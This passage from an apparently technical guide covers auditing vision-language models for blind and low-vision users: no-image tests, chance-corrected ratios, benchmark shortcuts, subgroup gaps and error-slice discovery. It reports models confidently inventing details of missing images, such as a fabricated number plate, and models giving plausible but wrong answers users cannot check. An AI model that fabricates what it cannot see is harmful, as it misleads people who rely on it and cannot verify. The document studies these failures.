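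The model could often recognise the workers from their writing. Geva and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false identifications. The score was between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive workers on CommonsenseQA, but stayed below 0.5 on MultiNLI.

Geva and colleagues also tested the model on workers who had written none of its training examples. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for groups of five occasional workers was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. On CommonsenseQA and MultiNLI, it fell in about half of the cases. Some workers may simply write harder questions, so they moved between 10% and 30% of a productive worker's examples into the training set and tested again on the rest. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which difficulty alone would not easily explain.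 It hardly changed on MultiNLI, which has 380 workers and over 400,000 examples.

Most test sets contain questions from the same people who wrote the training set. Real users did not write any of the training questions, so these tests tend to overstate how well the model serves them. Geva and colleagues recommend having different people write the training and test questions.

### The no-image test

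The no-image test applies the idea behind Gururangan and colleagues' classifier to visual questions. An auditor asks a model the questions without the images and sees how many it can still answer.

1. Run the model on every question with its image.
2. Run it again without the images, and keep the questions, answer options, instructions and settings the same. Some models cannot run without an image. *HumanVQA* (2026) gave these models a plain grey picture of the original size.
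3. For multiple-choice questions, run the model on the options alone. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) compares four conditions in this way: image and question, image only, question only, and neither, with the options present each time. A high score on the options alone means that the wrong answers give themselves away, as in VQA v1.
4. Work out the score for random guessing, and the score for always giving the most common answer.
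5. Count refusals and remarks about the missing image separately from wrong answers.
6. Repeat the runs, so that one lucky guess does not mark a question as answerable without its image, and break the results down by type of question and kind of asker.

The effect of removing images varies widely between test sets. In *HumanVQA*, models scored 57% to 94% with the images and 49% to 60% without them. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 scientific questions, and their average accuracy fell from 35.5% to 21.0% without the images. Their answers mentioned the missing image in only 9.2% of the runs without one.

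The most extreme case is MM-AU, a set of questions about videos of traffic accidents. In *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026) found that four multimodal models averaged 53.3% without the videos and 48.6% with them, compared with 20% for guessing. One model did worse as the number of frames increased. The same wording was the correct answer 234 times, so a model could score well by choosing it often.

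### Leading models without the pictures

In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford ran the no-image test on four leading models of 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They used six benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across the benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones.

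They also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On test questions it had not been trained on, it beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The language model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it had probably not memorised the answers. It must have learned regularities that the training and test questions share. The radiologists had not studied 100,000 practice questions from the same source, so the comparison reveals a weakness in the benchmark and does not measure who reads X-rays better.

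Without images, Gemini-3-Pro also scored higher on two benchmarks, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, when the instructions named the benchmark. Asadi and colleagues suspect that models learn the patterns of public datasets, and perhaps some leaked test questions, during training. The instructions in their main comparison always named the dataset, with and without images, so the 70% to 80% figure includes any help from the name. An auditor who wants to know how a model will treat ordinary users should leave the name out.

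The instructions can also affect the score. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they removed the image without comment. They suggest that the model works differently when it behaves as if it had an image. It may also just become more cautious when told the image is missing, and they did not examine its internal workings to find out. Either way, a test that asks the model to guess can underestimate how much it can answer without the image.

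### Subtracting chance

The share of accuracy that a model keeps is misleading if it includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 60% with images and 45% without them on questions with four options. These figures are invented. The raw ratio is 45 ÷ 60, or 75%. But guessing would give 25%, so the model beats guessing by 35 points with the images and by 20 points without them. It keeps 20 ÷ 35, or 57%, of what it could do beyond guessing. In general,

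share kept = (accuracy without images − chance) ÷ (accuracy with images − chance)

The distortion is greater with yes/no questions. If a model scores 70% with images and 50% without them by guessing at random, the raw ratio is 71% and the corrected ratio is 0%.

The correction can change which benchmark looks sound. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) applied it to one model on the BLINK and MathVerse benchmarks. The raw ratios were 0.83 for BLINK and 0.85 for MathVerse, but the corrected ratios were 0.27 and 0.66.

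Asadi and colleagues did not subtract chance, but they report how many questions three of their models answered correctly without images on three benchmarks, which is enough to make the correction in those cases. The corrected results for GPT-5.1 are below.

| Benchmark | Options | Without images | With images | Raw ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 5 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
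| MedXpertQA-MM | 5 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MMMU-Pro | 4 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |

Across all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the raw ratio averages 63% and the corrected ratio 47%, which is still a large share for questions that supposedly require an image. But the models differ a good deal. Gemini-3-Pro, for example, scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and 68.8% with them, a corrected ratio of 25%.

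Even a corrected ratio can be high for a reason other than shortcuts. Workers wrote the examples for *Adversarial NLI* (2019) to try to fool a model. In the second round of that dataset, a model trained on it scored 43.3% with both sentences and 42.6% with only one, where guessing gives 33.3%. The corrected ratio is 93%, mainly because the examples were so hard that the other sentence barely helped. An auditor should therefore report both accuracies as well as the ratio.

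### Training on the test set

The no-image test measures what a model can already answer without the image. The model might learn to answer many more questions this way if its training data had the same regularities as the test. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with cross-validation, which tests a model on examples it has not trained on.

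1. Divide the test questions at random into five parts.
2. Train a text-only language model on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the parts.
3. Score it on the remaining part.
4. Repeat until the model has been through this with each part left out.

Every question x then has a bias score, s(x). For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability that the model gives to the correct option when x is in the part left out. For a question with a numerical answer, it measures how close the model's answer is to the correct one. A high score means that the model can answer x from other questions in the test or from its general knowledge. Brown and colleagues separate these causes by subtracting the score that the same language model had before this training.

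On VSI-Bench, which asks about counts, sizes and positions in videos of rooms, the language model gained 17.9 points and reached 42.7% without any video. On CV-Bench, another benchmark of visual skills, it gained 13.1 points. Programs wrote most of these questions from templates, but the answers still follow patterns. More than half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2", which was also a very common answer in VQA v1. In the CV-Bench questions about which object is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of 64 cases.

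Some of the gain could have come from questions about the same room that ended up in different parts. When Brown and colleagues kept each room's questions in the same part, the gain was still 17.0 points.

These regularities can make training look more successful than it is. Brown and colleagues trained the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions from the same templates but about other rooms. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the videos and 18.8 points without them.

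They then removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, using hand-written filters for each question type, and released the rest as VSI-Bench-Debiased. On this smaller set, the trained video model's score fell from 44.7% to 32.0% without video and from 57.1% to 48.7% with it, so the benefit of seeing the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing as many questions at random left the benefit at 12.4 points. An automatic method that repeatedly removed the questions with the highest bias scores raised the benefit to between 14.1 and 14.7 points.

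The improvement was large for only two of the seven models they tested, and they did not repeat the cross-validation on the reduced set. The filters also changed what the benchmark measures, because they removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2% of the easy ones. A filter like this could remove most of the questions that one group asks from a test of how well a model serves different groups, so an auditor should count how many questions each group loses.

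Asadi and colleagues use a stricter filter, discarding every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. This removed 77% of MicroVQA. Luck alone would account for much of that, since if three models guess independently among five options, at least one is right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). On the remaining questions, GPT-5.1 scored below chance with the images, at 15.4%, partly because the filter had kept only questions that the model had got wrong without them.

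Korkut and colleagues also measure whether the video makes the correct answer more probable, so a question can stay in the test even if a model once guessed it. For a model not used in the filtering, this changed the effect of video on MM-AU from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 7.4. They report that Asadi and colleagues' method left questions on which video lowered accuracy by 19.9 points, but the accuracies they give for those questions, 23.5% with video and about 15% without, imply a gain of 8.6 points.

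### Knowledge or a shortcut

A model that answers correctly without seeing the image may be using knowledge rather than a shortcut. Agrawal and colleagues gave the example of a model that answers "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana. A person with closed eyes would give the same answer, based on what they know about bananas.

Brown and colleagues have good evidence that models can answer questions about images from knowledge rather than from patterns in the test's questions. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a benchmark of university-level subjects, without the images. But when they trained a language model on MMMU's own questions, its score fell by 0.7 points on their main measure. Its simple accuracy rose by 5.4 points, about as much as on a benchmark whose makers had selected questions that need the image. Larger language models also did better on MMMU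 without images, as expected if they were using knowledge, while size made no difference on VSI-Bench.

A model's score without the image cannot show whether it answers from knowledge or from shortcuts. The distinction helps a developer decide what to correct, but it matters less to a user. Someone who asks the colour of the banana in their hand probably wants to know whether it is ripe. If the banana is green, "yellow" is the wrong answer, even though it is a sensible guess about bananas in general.

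A model that answers correctly without the image may still use the image when it has one. To find out, an auditor has to change the image and see whether the answer changes. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) includes a test that replaces the original X-ray with one showing the opposite finding. The test is needed because ordinary accuracy reveals little about whether a model uses the image. A text-only model scored 55.3% on all the questions, higher than two of the multimodal models in the comparison.

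Testing a model without the image also cannot reveal shortcuts within the image. If every training photograph of one brand of soup shows the same kitchen worktop, a model may learn to identify the soup by the worktop. It could not identify the soup without the image, so it would seem to be reading the label.

### A benchmark that resists the test

Models gain little by guessing on some recent benchmarks. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has 522 questions about things people infer from a picture or video at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. People scored 93.1%. The best of 25 models, GPT-6-astra, scored 53.6% with the pictures and videos and 6.6% without them. In three attempts at each question without them, it answered only 4 of the 522 correctly every time. Most of its correct answers without them were to questions with two possible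 answers, where it chose one and made up supporting detail.

The questions have no options to choose from, and an answer counts only if it meets every requirement that the question's writer listed. Reviewers also rejected 85% of the questions submitted. Free-form answers alone would not have been enough to stop models from answering without the images. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, the model Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy on ordinary free-form questions when the images were removed. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) describes another benchmark, on which removing the image lowers models' scores by 34 to 61 points even on the easiest form of the questions.

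A high score on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* would be weak evidence of how well a model reads food packages. Its reviewers discarded questions that could be answered from a close-up of the picture. That excludes reading a date or a brand name, which is much of what VizWiz users wanted.

### When the photograph does not contain the answer

Blind users often take photographs that do not show what they want to know, such as the expiry date on a carton. A model that answers from patterns in its training data will still give a plausible date. Unlike a sighted user, who can look at the carton, a blind user may have no way to notice the mistake. A test for these users has to check whether the model responds that the photograph does not show the answer.

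Tests of unanswerable questions can contain shortcuts. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) trained small classifiers to predict whether a question was answerable from the question alone or from the image alone. On a benchmark called MM-UPD, a classifier that saw only the question and its options was 90.2% accurate. The makers of another benchmark, TUBench, created unanswerable questions about tables by blanking out cells. On those table questions, a classifier that saw only the image was right more than 99% of the time. A model could therefore do well on either benchmark by detecting how the unanswerable questions were made, which would not help it when a thumb covers the date on a real carton.

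Many of these tests also offer "unanswerable" as an option or ask the model directly whether the question has an answer, though users do neither. He and Chen built a new benchmark from unedited photographs, removed the questions whose wording gave away the result, and tested eleven models in both ways.

| Models | Unanswerable questions declined, when simply asked the question | Unanswerable questions identified, when asked whether it can be answered | Answerable questions wrongly rejected in the second case |
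|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models | 11.4% | 78.0% | 22.8% |
| Three closed models | 16.3% | 94.9% | 31.6% |

The low figures in the first column are closer to what a user would experience. The models can often detect the problem when prompted to check for it, but they seldom report it otherwise. Prompting a model to check every question first would only partly solve this, because the closed models then rejected almost a third of the answerable questions. A blind user would have to retake those photographs for no reason.

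He and Chen's photographs are clear, and a language model wrote the questions, so the figures may differ for blurred or badly framed pictures from blind users.

A user's photograph may also fail to upload, and the model may still respond with a detailed, invented description. Asadi and colleagues asked several models 200 questions about images without attaching any images. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. When asked for a car's number plate, Gemini-3-Pro gave a complete Texas registration. Most of the models invented details more often when told to rely on the visual evidence, an instruction that evaluators commonly add.

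An auditor can make a fairer test by asking "When does this expire?" about two photographs of the same carton, one that shows the date and one in which it is blurred, covered or out of frame. Because the question is the same, its wording cannot reveal which picture contains the answer. The auditor can also ask about the brand when it is still readable in the poor picture, so that blur alone does not reveal whether a question can be answered. The model should receive only the picture and the question. It passes if it reads the date in the first picture and says that it cannot see the date in the second.

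## Finding the users and question types a model serves poorly

A model can use its images properly on most questions and still fail particular people. An overall score won't reveal this, because it averages over everyone in the test, in whatever proportions they appear. An auditor can compare results for known groups, such as blind and sighted users, or questions about text and colour. It is also worth searching the model's mistakes for groups that nobody thought to list.

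### What blind users ask about

An auditor can start by comparing the questions before running any model. In *Vision Skills Needed to Answer Visual Questions*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied 27,263 questions, about 22,200 of them from VizWiz and the rest from VQA v2. Five crowd workers looked at each question with its picture and answers and ticked every skill needed to answer it. A skill counted if most of them ticked it.

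| Skill | VizWiz (blind users) | VQA v2 (sighted crowd workers) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | 93.25% | 97.91% |
| Reading text | 45.33% | 5.72% |
| Recognising colours | 22.06% | 16.70% |
| Counting | 1.49% | 16.56% |

Blind users' questions required reading text about eight times as often as the VQA v2 workers' questions, and required counting about one-eleventh as often. The columns add up to more than 100% because 62% of the questions in VizWiz and 37% of those in VQA v2 need several skills.

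Two of Zeng and colleagues' choices about which questions to include affect these figures a little, though neither could account for most of the contrast. They left out the VizWiz questions that workers had marked as unanswerable. Someone who sent a blurred photograph of a label may well have wanted it read, so the true share of reading requests could be higher. For part of the VQA v2 sample, they drew equal numbers of questions with yes/no, numerical and other answers, which probably inflates the share that need counting. They cite an earlier figure of 12.31% for that share, from the paper that introduced VQA v1.

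The same skill can also cover different tasks. In the VizWiz questions that need reading, common words include "box", "flavor" and "bottle", while in VQA v2 they are "time", "number", "clock" and "sign". Reading the time from a station clock counts as reading text, but it is weak evidence that a model can read cooking instructions. An auditor should therefore record both the skill and what the user wants to read.

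Sorting thousands of questions by hand is slow, but a model can do part of the work. Zeng and colleagues trained one to predict, from the image and question, whether answering a VizWiz question requires reading text. It reached an F1 score of 0.76, compared with 0.45 for random guessing. Its score for counting, which is rare in VizWiz, was only 0.39, so a person would still have to check the rare types.

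### How an average hides a gap

A model's overall accuracy is its accuracy on each type of question, weighted by how common that type is:

overall accuracy = Σ (share of type × accuracy on type)

Suppose a model correctly answers 40% of the questions that need reading and 80% of all others. These accuracies are invented, but the share of questions that need reading comes from the table above. On the VQA v2 mix, the model scores 0.0572 × 40% + 0.9428 × 80%, or about 78%. On the blind users' mix, it scores 0.4533 × 40% + 0.5467 × 80%, or about 62%. Its accuracy on each type of question is the same in both mixes, but blind users get a wrong answer 38% of the time instead of 22% because more of their questions need reading.

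The mix of questions also affects which improvements a developer notices. If better training raised accuracy on reading questions from 40% to 60%, the overall score would rise by 1.1 points on the VQA v2 mix and by 9.1 points on the blind users' mix. A developer who watched only VQA v2 might mistake the gain for noise.

Now suppose the model also reads text less accurately in blind users' photographs, at 30% instead of 40%. Their score falls to 57%, about 20 points below the VQA v2 score. Scoring both groups on the same mix of questions shows that about 16 of those points come from the difference in mix and 4.5 from the poorer reading. The 16-point gap would shrink if the model became better at reading in general, while closing the 4.5-point gap would require better handling of blind users' pictures.

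Blind users' photographs do not always make a task harder. Zeng and colleagues tested the off-the-shelf tools of the time on VizWiz and VQA v2. The best text reader reached about 42% of human performance on VizWiz and 34% on VQA v2, and the best colour tool reached 56% and 44%. One possible reason, they suggest, is that blind users often fill the frame with the thing they are asking about. For objects and counting, the tools did better on VQA v2. The scoring was generous, because an answer counted if it appeared anywhere in the tool's output. A tool could score well on a question about a packet's flavour by returning every word on the packet, but the user would have to listen to all of it.

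### How certain a gap is

A measured gap comes from a sample of questions, so it needs an interval. If a model is right on a share p₁ of n₁ questions from one group and a share p₂ of n₂ questions from another, an approximate 95% interval for the gap is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

If a model scores 60% on 200 questions from blind users and 70% on 2,000 questions from sighted users, the gap is 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 17 points. A gap probably exists, but it could be trivial or very large.

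The smaller group causes 92% of the uncertainty in this example, so a larger general test set would barely improve the comparison. Even with unlimited questions from sighted users, the interval would only narrow from about ±7.1 to ±6.8 points. To reach ±3 points, the auditor would need about 1,860 questions from blind users.

The formula also treats every question as independent evidence. If 20 people ask ten questions each, one person's poor camera may spoil all ten of theirs. To correct for this, statisticians measure the correlation ρ between results from the same person and multiply the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per person. With ρ = 0.1 and m = 10 the factor is 1.9, so the 200 questions give about as much information as 105 independent ones. The interval for the gap then runs from 0.4 to 19.6 points.

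An auditor who doesn't know ρ can use a cluster bootstrap. A program draws people at random from the sample, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap using all the questions from each person it draws. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Groups also overlap. If most of the older people in a test are blind, an apparent gap by age may be a gap by vision. The auditor can compare older and younger people among the blind users only, but each added characteristic makes the subgroups smaller. Five yes/no characteristics make 32 combinations, which leaves about six of the 200 questions for each on average.

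Testing many groups creates false alarms too. With 20 independent comparisons and no real gaps, the chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A standard correction divides the accepted error rate of 5% by the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons, each 95% interval widens to a 99.75% interval, so the original one of 3 to 17 points becomes −1 to 21. An interval that includes zero does not show that a group is well served, because the auditor may have asked too few of its members.

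### How multimodal models serve BLV users

The most detailed recent evidence comes from a two-week diary study, *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026). Twenty blind and low-vision (BLV) people used a phone application that sent each photograph they took to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which described the photograph in one sentence and then answered follow-up questions. Participants used the application in late 2024, so the study's error rates are for a model that newer ones have long surpassed.

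The researchers judged 549 of the follow-up questions answerable from the photograph. GPT-4o answered 56.6% of them fully and correctly, and another 6.4% correctly but incompletely. Its answers were wholly or partly wrong for 22.2%, and it declined to answer 10.8%. For the rest, the connection failed or the reply ignored the question.

Requests to read text or graphics were the most common, and GPT-4o's answers to them were among the least reliable. Of 156 such questions, GPT-4o gave wholly or partly false answers to 54, or 34.6%, and declined to answer another 28. On all other questions, 17.3% of its answers were wholly or partly false. The formula above gives an interval of about 9 to 26 percentage points for this difference. The uncertainty is greater than that interval suggests, because all the questions came from only 20 people, some of whom asked far more than others.

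The application's one-sentence descriptions contained nothing false in 91.8% of cases. A benchmark that scored only captions would have rated the application as nearly perfect and missed the problems that began when people asked for the detail they needed.

Users' ratings would not have revealed the problem either. Participants rated the information 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness on average. Many errors were plausible, such as a dose of 100 mg instead of 200 mg. One participant asked whether a cheese had blue mould, and the application replied that it did not, but a friend nearby could see the mould. Low trust ratings typically followed errors that the participant could check, so satisfaction surveys probably undercount errors that users can't check.

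GPT-4o also refused some people more often than others. It repeatedly declined to tell one participant about gender or eye colour, but described two others' appearance to them. An auditor should compare refusal rates between groups as well as errors.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues recruited only experienced users, and beginners may fare worse. They also had no sighted participants, so they could not measure a gap between blind and low-vision (BLV) users and sighted users. Such a gap exists for CLIP models, which match images with text and are about 15 percentage points less accurate on BLV users' images.

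Accuracy is only part of what makes an answer useful. In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, Kim, An and colleagues (2025) asked six blind and low-vision people to judge model-written descriptions of street scenes. The participants preferred a short overview followed by details, with directions and distances in metres or steps. They disliked general warnings to watch out for cars. They disagreed on how much detail to include, which suggests that no single answer length suits all blind and low-vision users.

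To collect more ratings, Kim and colleagues turned these preferences into criteria such as correct direction, correct distance and safety, and had 25 sighted people score descriptions against them. Kim and colleagues dropped their original question about fear because sighted raters can check whether a kerb is on the left, but can't tell whether a description would make a blind person feel safe enough to keep walking. They also chose pictures that sighted raters could make out and that contained at least five detectable objects, which leaves out many of the bad photographs that cause trouble in practice.

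Researchers still use VizWiz to test models on such photographs. *HalluPrism* (2026) uses 4,319 VizWiz questions to study how models behave when a picture is blurred, badly framed or incomplete. It instructs the model to reply "unanswerable" when the picture is too unclear. Models detect such cases far more often when prompted to check, as He and Chen's results showed, so the test may overstate how often an ordinary user would be told that a photograph is too unclear.

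### Language, country and skin tone

Differences by language are hard to measure because people who speak different languages also tend to photograph different things. In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by asking about the same pictures in several languages. They tested 16 models on 2,366 human-written questions about 1,117 images from Polish life. The best, a large Qwen3.5 model in its reasoning mode, scored 71.5%.

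They then asked the models 465 of the questions in Polish, English and German. The best model lost about 7 points when the questions were in English or German. A much smaller Qwen3.5 model gained 8.3 points in English and 6.1 in German. GPT-5.4 also did better in English, although it was among the strongest in Polish. Two models of the same family can therefore do better in different languages, so an auditor has to measure the language gap for each model.

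Part of the loss in translation may come from the set-up, because open-ended answers had to be in Polish whatever the language of the question, and some questions concerned Polish idioms or grammar, which rarely translate exactly. The benchmark also measures cultural knowledge more than everyday help. Only 5% of the questions test general image understanding, and every model scored highest on those, with the best reaching 86.6%. A Polish speaker who wants a milk carton read aloud might be served much better than the overall score suggests.

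Comparisons by country, income and skin tone need similar controls. Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) mention in *VISLIX* that skin tone may affect whether a system detects pedestrians, but a fair test has to compare people in the same light and at the same distance. For income, an auditor could ask "What is this?" about objects with the same function in richer and poorer homes. Stoves in these homes may look very different, so the test should also include similar-looking stoves from both. That would help show whether errors come from unfamiliar objects or from poor cameras or dim rooms.

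### Easy questions that models answer inconsistently

Most of the figures so far measure accuracy on single answers, but someone who relies on a model many times a day also needs it to be right every time. Suppose a model is right on 98% of questions from one group and 94% from another, a gap of 4 points. If errors are independent, the chance that it answers 16 questions in a row correctly is 72% (0.98¹⁶) for the first group and 37% (0.94¹⁶) for the second.

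*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of consistency on tasks that people find easy, such as counting the mugs with no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three close variants. Images appear in 58% of the families. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

If a model is right in c of its six attempts, the probability that four attempts drawn at random from the six are all right is

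C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts from c. A model with five right answers out of six has an ordinary accuracy of 83%, but a consistency of only 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. Kelly and colleagues multiply these values across the four questions in a family, so a full score requires 16 correct answers in a row.

| Model | Single attempt, all questions | All 16 attempts, all families | All 16, maths and symbols | All 16, vision |
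|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% | 70.3% | 26.1% |

The vision column covers colours, counting, reading text, following arrows and reading charts. It is based on 51 families, so its intervals are wide. Resampling whole families gives an interval of 49% to 75% for Claude Fable 5.2. About 73% of all wrong answers were visual perception errors, most often a misjudged position or direction, or a wrong count.

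Letting a model think for longer does little to fix poor label reading. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency fell by 42.4 points on maths and symbols but by only 3.1 points on vision.

Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for the human testers but among the hardest for the models. A sighted developer who picks test questions by how difficult they seem will therefore tend to skip the ones that blind users most need answered.

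The benchmark overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because its makers kept only questions that at least one of several models had got wrong. Its pictures also don't come from BLV users. An audit can still use its method by asking each group's questions several times, with small changes of wording or camera angle, and comparing how often the model answers every version of a question correctly for each group.

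### Groups that nobody listed

Comparing known groups can miss the condition that causes the errors. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues describe an earlier evaluation in which two reading aids for blind people, Seeing AI and OrCam, read 100% of the words in flat printed material such as magazines, but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. An evaluator is unlikely to have listed questions about curved labels as a group to compare.

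This is an error slice, a coherent subset of examples on which a model does markedly worse than on the whole. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, define the search for one as follows. Let f be a trained model and ℓ its loss on an example, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A slicing function g looks at an example and returns 1 if it belongs to the slice and 0 if not. The slice qualifies if

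E[ℓ | g = 1] > E[ℓ] + ε

where E is the average and ε is a margin that the auditor chooses. With an overall error rate of 20% and a margin of 10 points, the error rate in the slice must exceed 30%.

The slice must also be as coherent as possible. Otherwise the search could simply return every example the model got wrong, a slice with a 100% error rate but no practical use. The search must use examples from outside the training data, because a large model may fit its training examples almost perfectly and make few errors on them.

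**Clustering the errors.** One way to find slices is to group similar mistakes. Yan and colleagues' VISLIX, which checks systems that detect objects such as cars, follows these steps.

1. Represent each detection, right or wrong, by numbers that describe the object and its surroundings.
2. Compress these numbers to ten dimensions.
3. Look for dense groups among the errors, and set isolated errors aside.
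4. Find correct detections close to each group, and calculate how often the system fails in that region.
5. Have language and vision models describe what the errors in each group share.

Step 4 is easy to forget. A clustering program given only errors will always return groups, and some may be large just because their subject is common. If a third of all photographs show bottles, a large cluster of failed bottle questions is not evidence that bottles are difficult.

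Yu and colleagues instead search for high error and coherence at the same time. They connect each of n examples to its nearest neighbours, and give every example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 so as to maximise

Σ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

where qᵢⱼ is 1 if example j is among the nearest neighbours of example i, and 0 otherwise. The first sum rewards the choice of examples with large errors, and the second rewards the choice of neighbours. The auditor sets λ, the importance of coherence, and a limit on the size of the slice.

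They compared this method with three older clustering methods on a benchmark where the true slices are known. They scored each method by the share of the top ten examples in a proposed slice that belonged to the true one. Across three kinds of slice, the older methods averaged between 18% and 53%, and the new one between 47% and 61%. So even with the best method, four or five of the first ten examples an auditor looks at may not belong to the true slice.

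For visual questions, the auditor would represent the image and the question together. The resulting groups depend on what that representation captures. If the image encoder learned to ignore blur, blurred pictures will not be grouped together, even if the model handles them badly.

**Mining rules.** Rules are easier to read than clusters. In *Explicit Bias Discovery in Visual Question Answering Models*, Manjunatha, Saini and Davis (2019) mined rules with a technique that shops use to find which products people buy together. They ran a model on more than 200,000 questions from VQA v2 and turned each into a set of items: the words of the question, the model's answer, and a "visual word" for the part of the picture the model focused on. To make the visual words, they sorted 300,000 image patches into 1,250 groups by similarity.

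A program then searched for rules of the form "if A, then C". The support of a rule is the share of all questions that contain both A and C. Its confidence is the share of questions with A that also contain C. Manjunatha and colleagues kept the rules that led from the question and image to the answer and had a confidence above 0.2.

The model answered "safety" to 77% of questions containing the words "why" and "helmet". The rule linking those words to that answer contained no visual word, which suggests that the model gave the answer whatever the picture showed. When asked how many letters were in a picture of a stop sign, the model answered "4" with a confidence of 0.71.

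For questions about what a man was doing, the program found rules that led to the answers "surfing", "skateboarding", "snowboarding" and "playing Wii", but for women it found only a rule for "texting". This may reflect a stereotype in the photographs, as Manjunatha and colleagues suggest, but the evidence is weak. The texting rule had a support of 0.0019%, or about four questions out of 200,000, and a confidence of 0.4, which means the model gave that answer to roughly four of ten matching questions.

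These rules describe the model's answers, right or wrong, so they don't identify error slices. To find those, an auditor can add "wrong" to the set of items for each failed question and search for rules that predict it. A rule is worth examining if its confidence is well above the overall error rate. The method still depends on its vocabulary. The visual words here captured colour poorly, and one mixed scissors with toothbrushes. Object tags or captions could replace them for a current model.

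A language model can also suggest where another model might fail. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to list likely difficulties for a task, such as detecting a bicycle at night or one lying on the ground, and to suggest more from captions of sample images. For visual questions, the list might include a thumb covering the label or print that curves round a tin.

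A vision-language model then judges how well each example fits each suggestion. It answers "yes" or "no", and the method turns its scores for the two words into a number between 0 and 1:

match = exp(score for yes) ÷ (exp(score for yes) + exp(score for no))

If darkness causes failures, the error rate should rise as pictures match "at night" more closely. GH-ESD therefore sorts the pictures with match scores above 0.5, moves a window along them and fits a line to the errors in each window. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope is above 0.2. A single error rate for all "night" pictures would be less reliable, because the vision-language model may have put the wrong pictures in the group.

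On a benchmark of detection errors, 73% of the top ten examples belonged to the true slice, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. However, the benchmark is easier than real use because every error outside the predefined slices was replaced with the correct result, leaving few stray errors to mislead the search. Choosing the steepest of many windows also favours chance patterns, especially as a window can contain as few as five examples.

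Auditors often notice a few related failures and want to find the rest of the group, or slice. In active slice discovery, a program learns from a few labelled examples to predict which others belong to the slice. It then selects the examples with the least certain predictions for a person to label, and learns from those labels.

Zhang, Wald and colleagues tried this on online comments from a toxic-language dataset in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025). After a person labeled 250 of the 12,504 comments, the program classified comments as in or out of one slice with 85.8% accuracy. A program that always answered "no" would be about as accurate if the slice held 14% of the comments, so the figure should be compared with a baseline. Slices about an identity, such as comments about women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels. Accuracy on some other slices hardly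 improved with fewer than 1,000 labels, probably because their comments had few words in common.

That study did not test the method on images, but it would suit an audit in which expert time is scarce. A sighted person would have to confirm that an answer about a photograph is wrong, but blind and low-vision users are better placed to judge which failures disrupt the same task, such as taking medicine, and so belong together.

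### Why slices need fresh data

All these methods search through many possible groups and report the worst, so some of the slices they find will be false. Suppose a model has an error rate of 20% on every kind of question, and a program examines 1,000 separate groups of 20 questions. By chance, about 32 of the groups will contain eight or more errors, an error rate of at least 40%. Each will look like a serious weakness, and a language model will easily produce a description of what its questions have in common.

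Faulty scoring can also make a model appear to fail on a slice of questions it answers correctly. If the reference answers use "soda" and the model uses "pop", a whole cluster of drinks questions may be marked wrong. An auditor should read the answers in a slice before concluding that the model is at fault.

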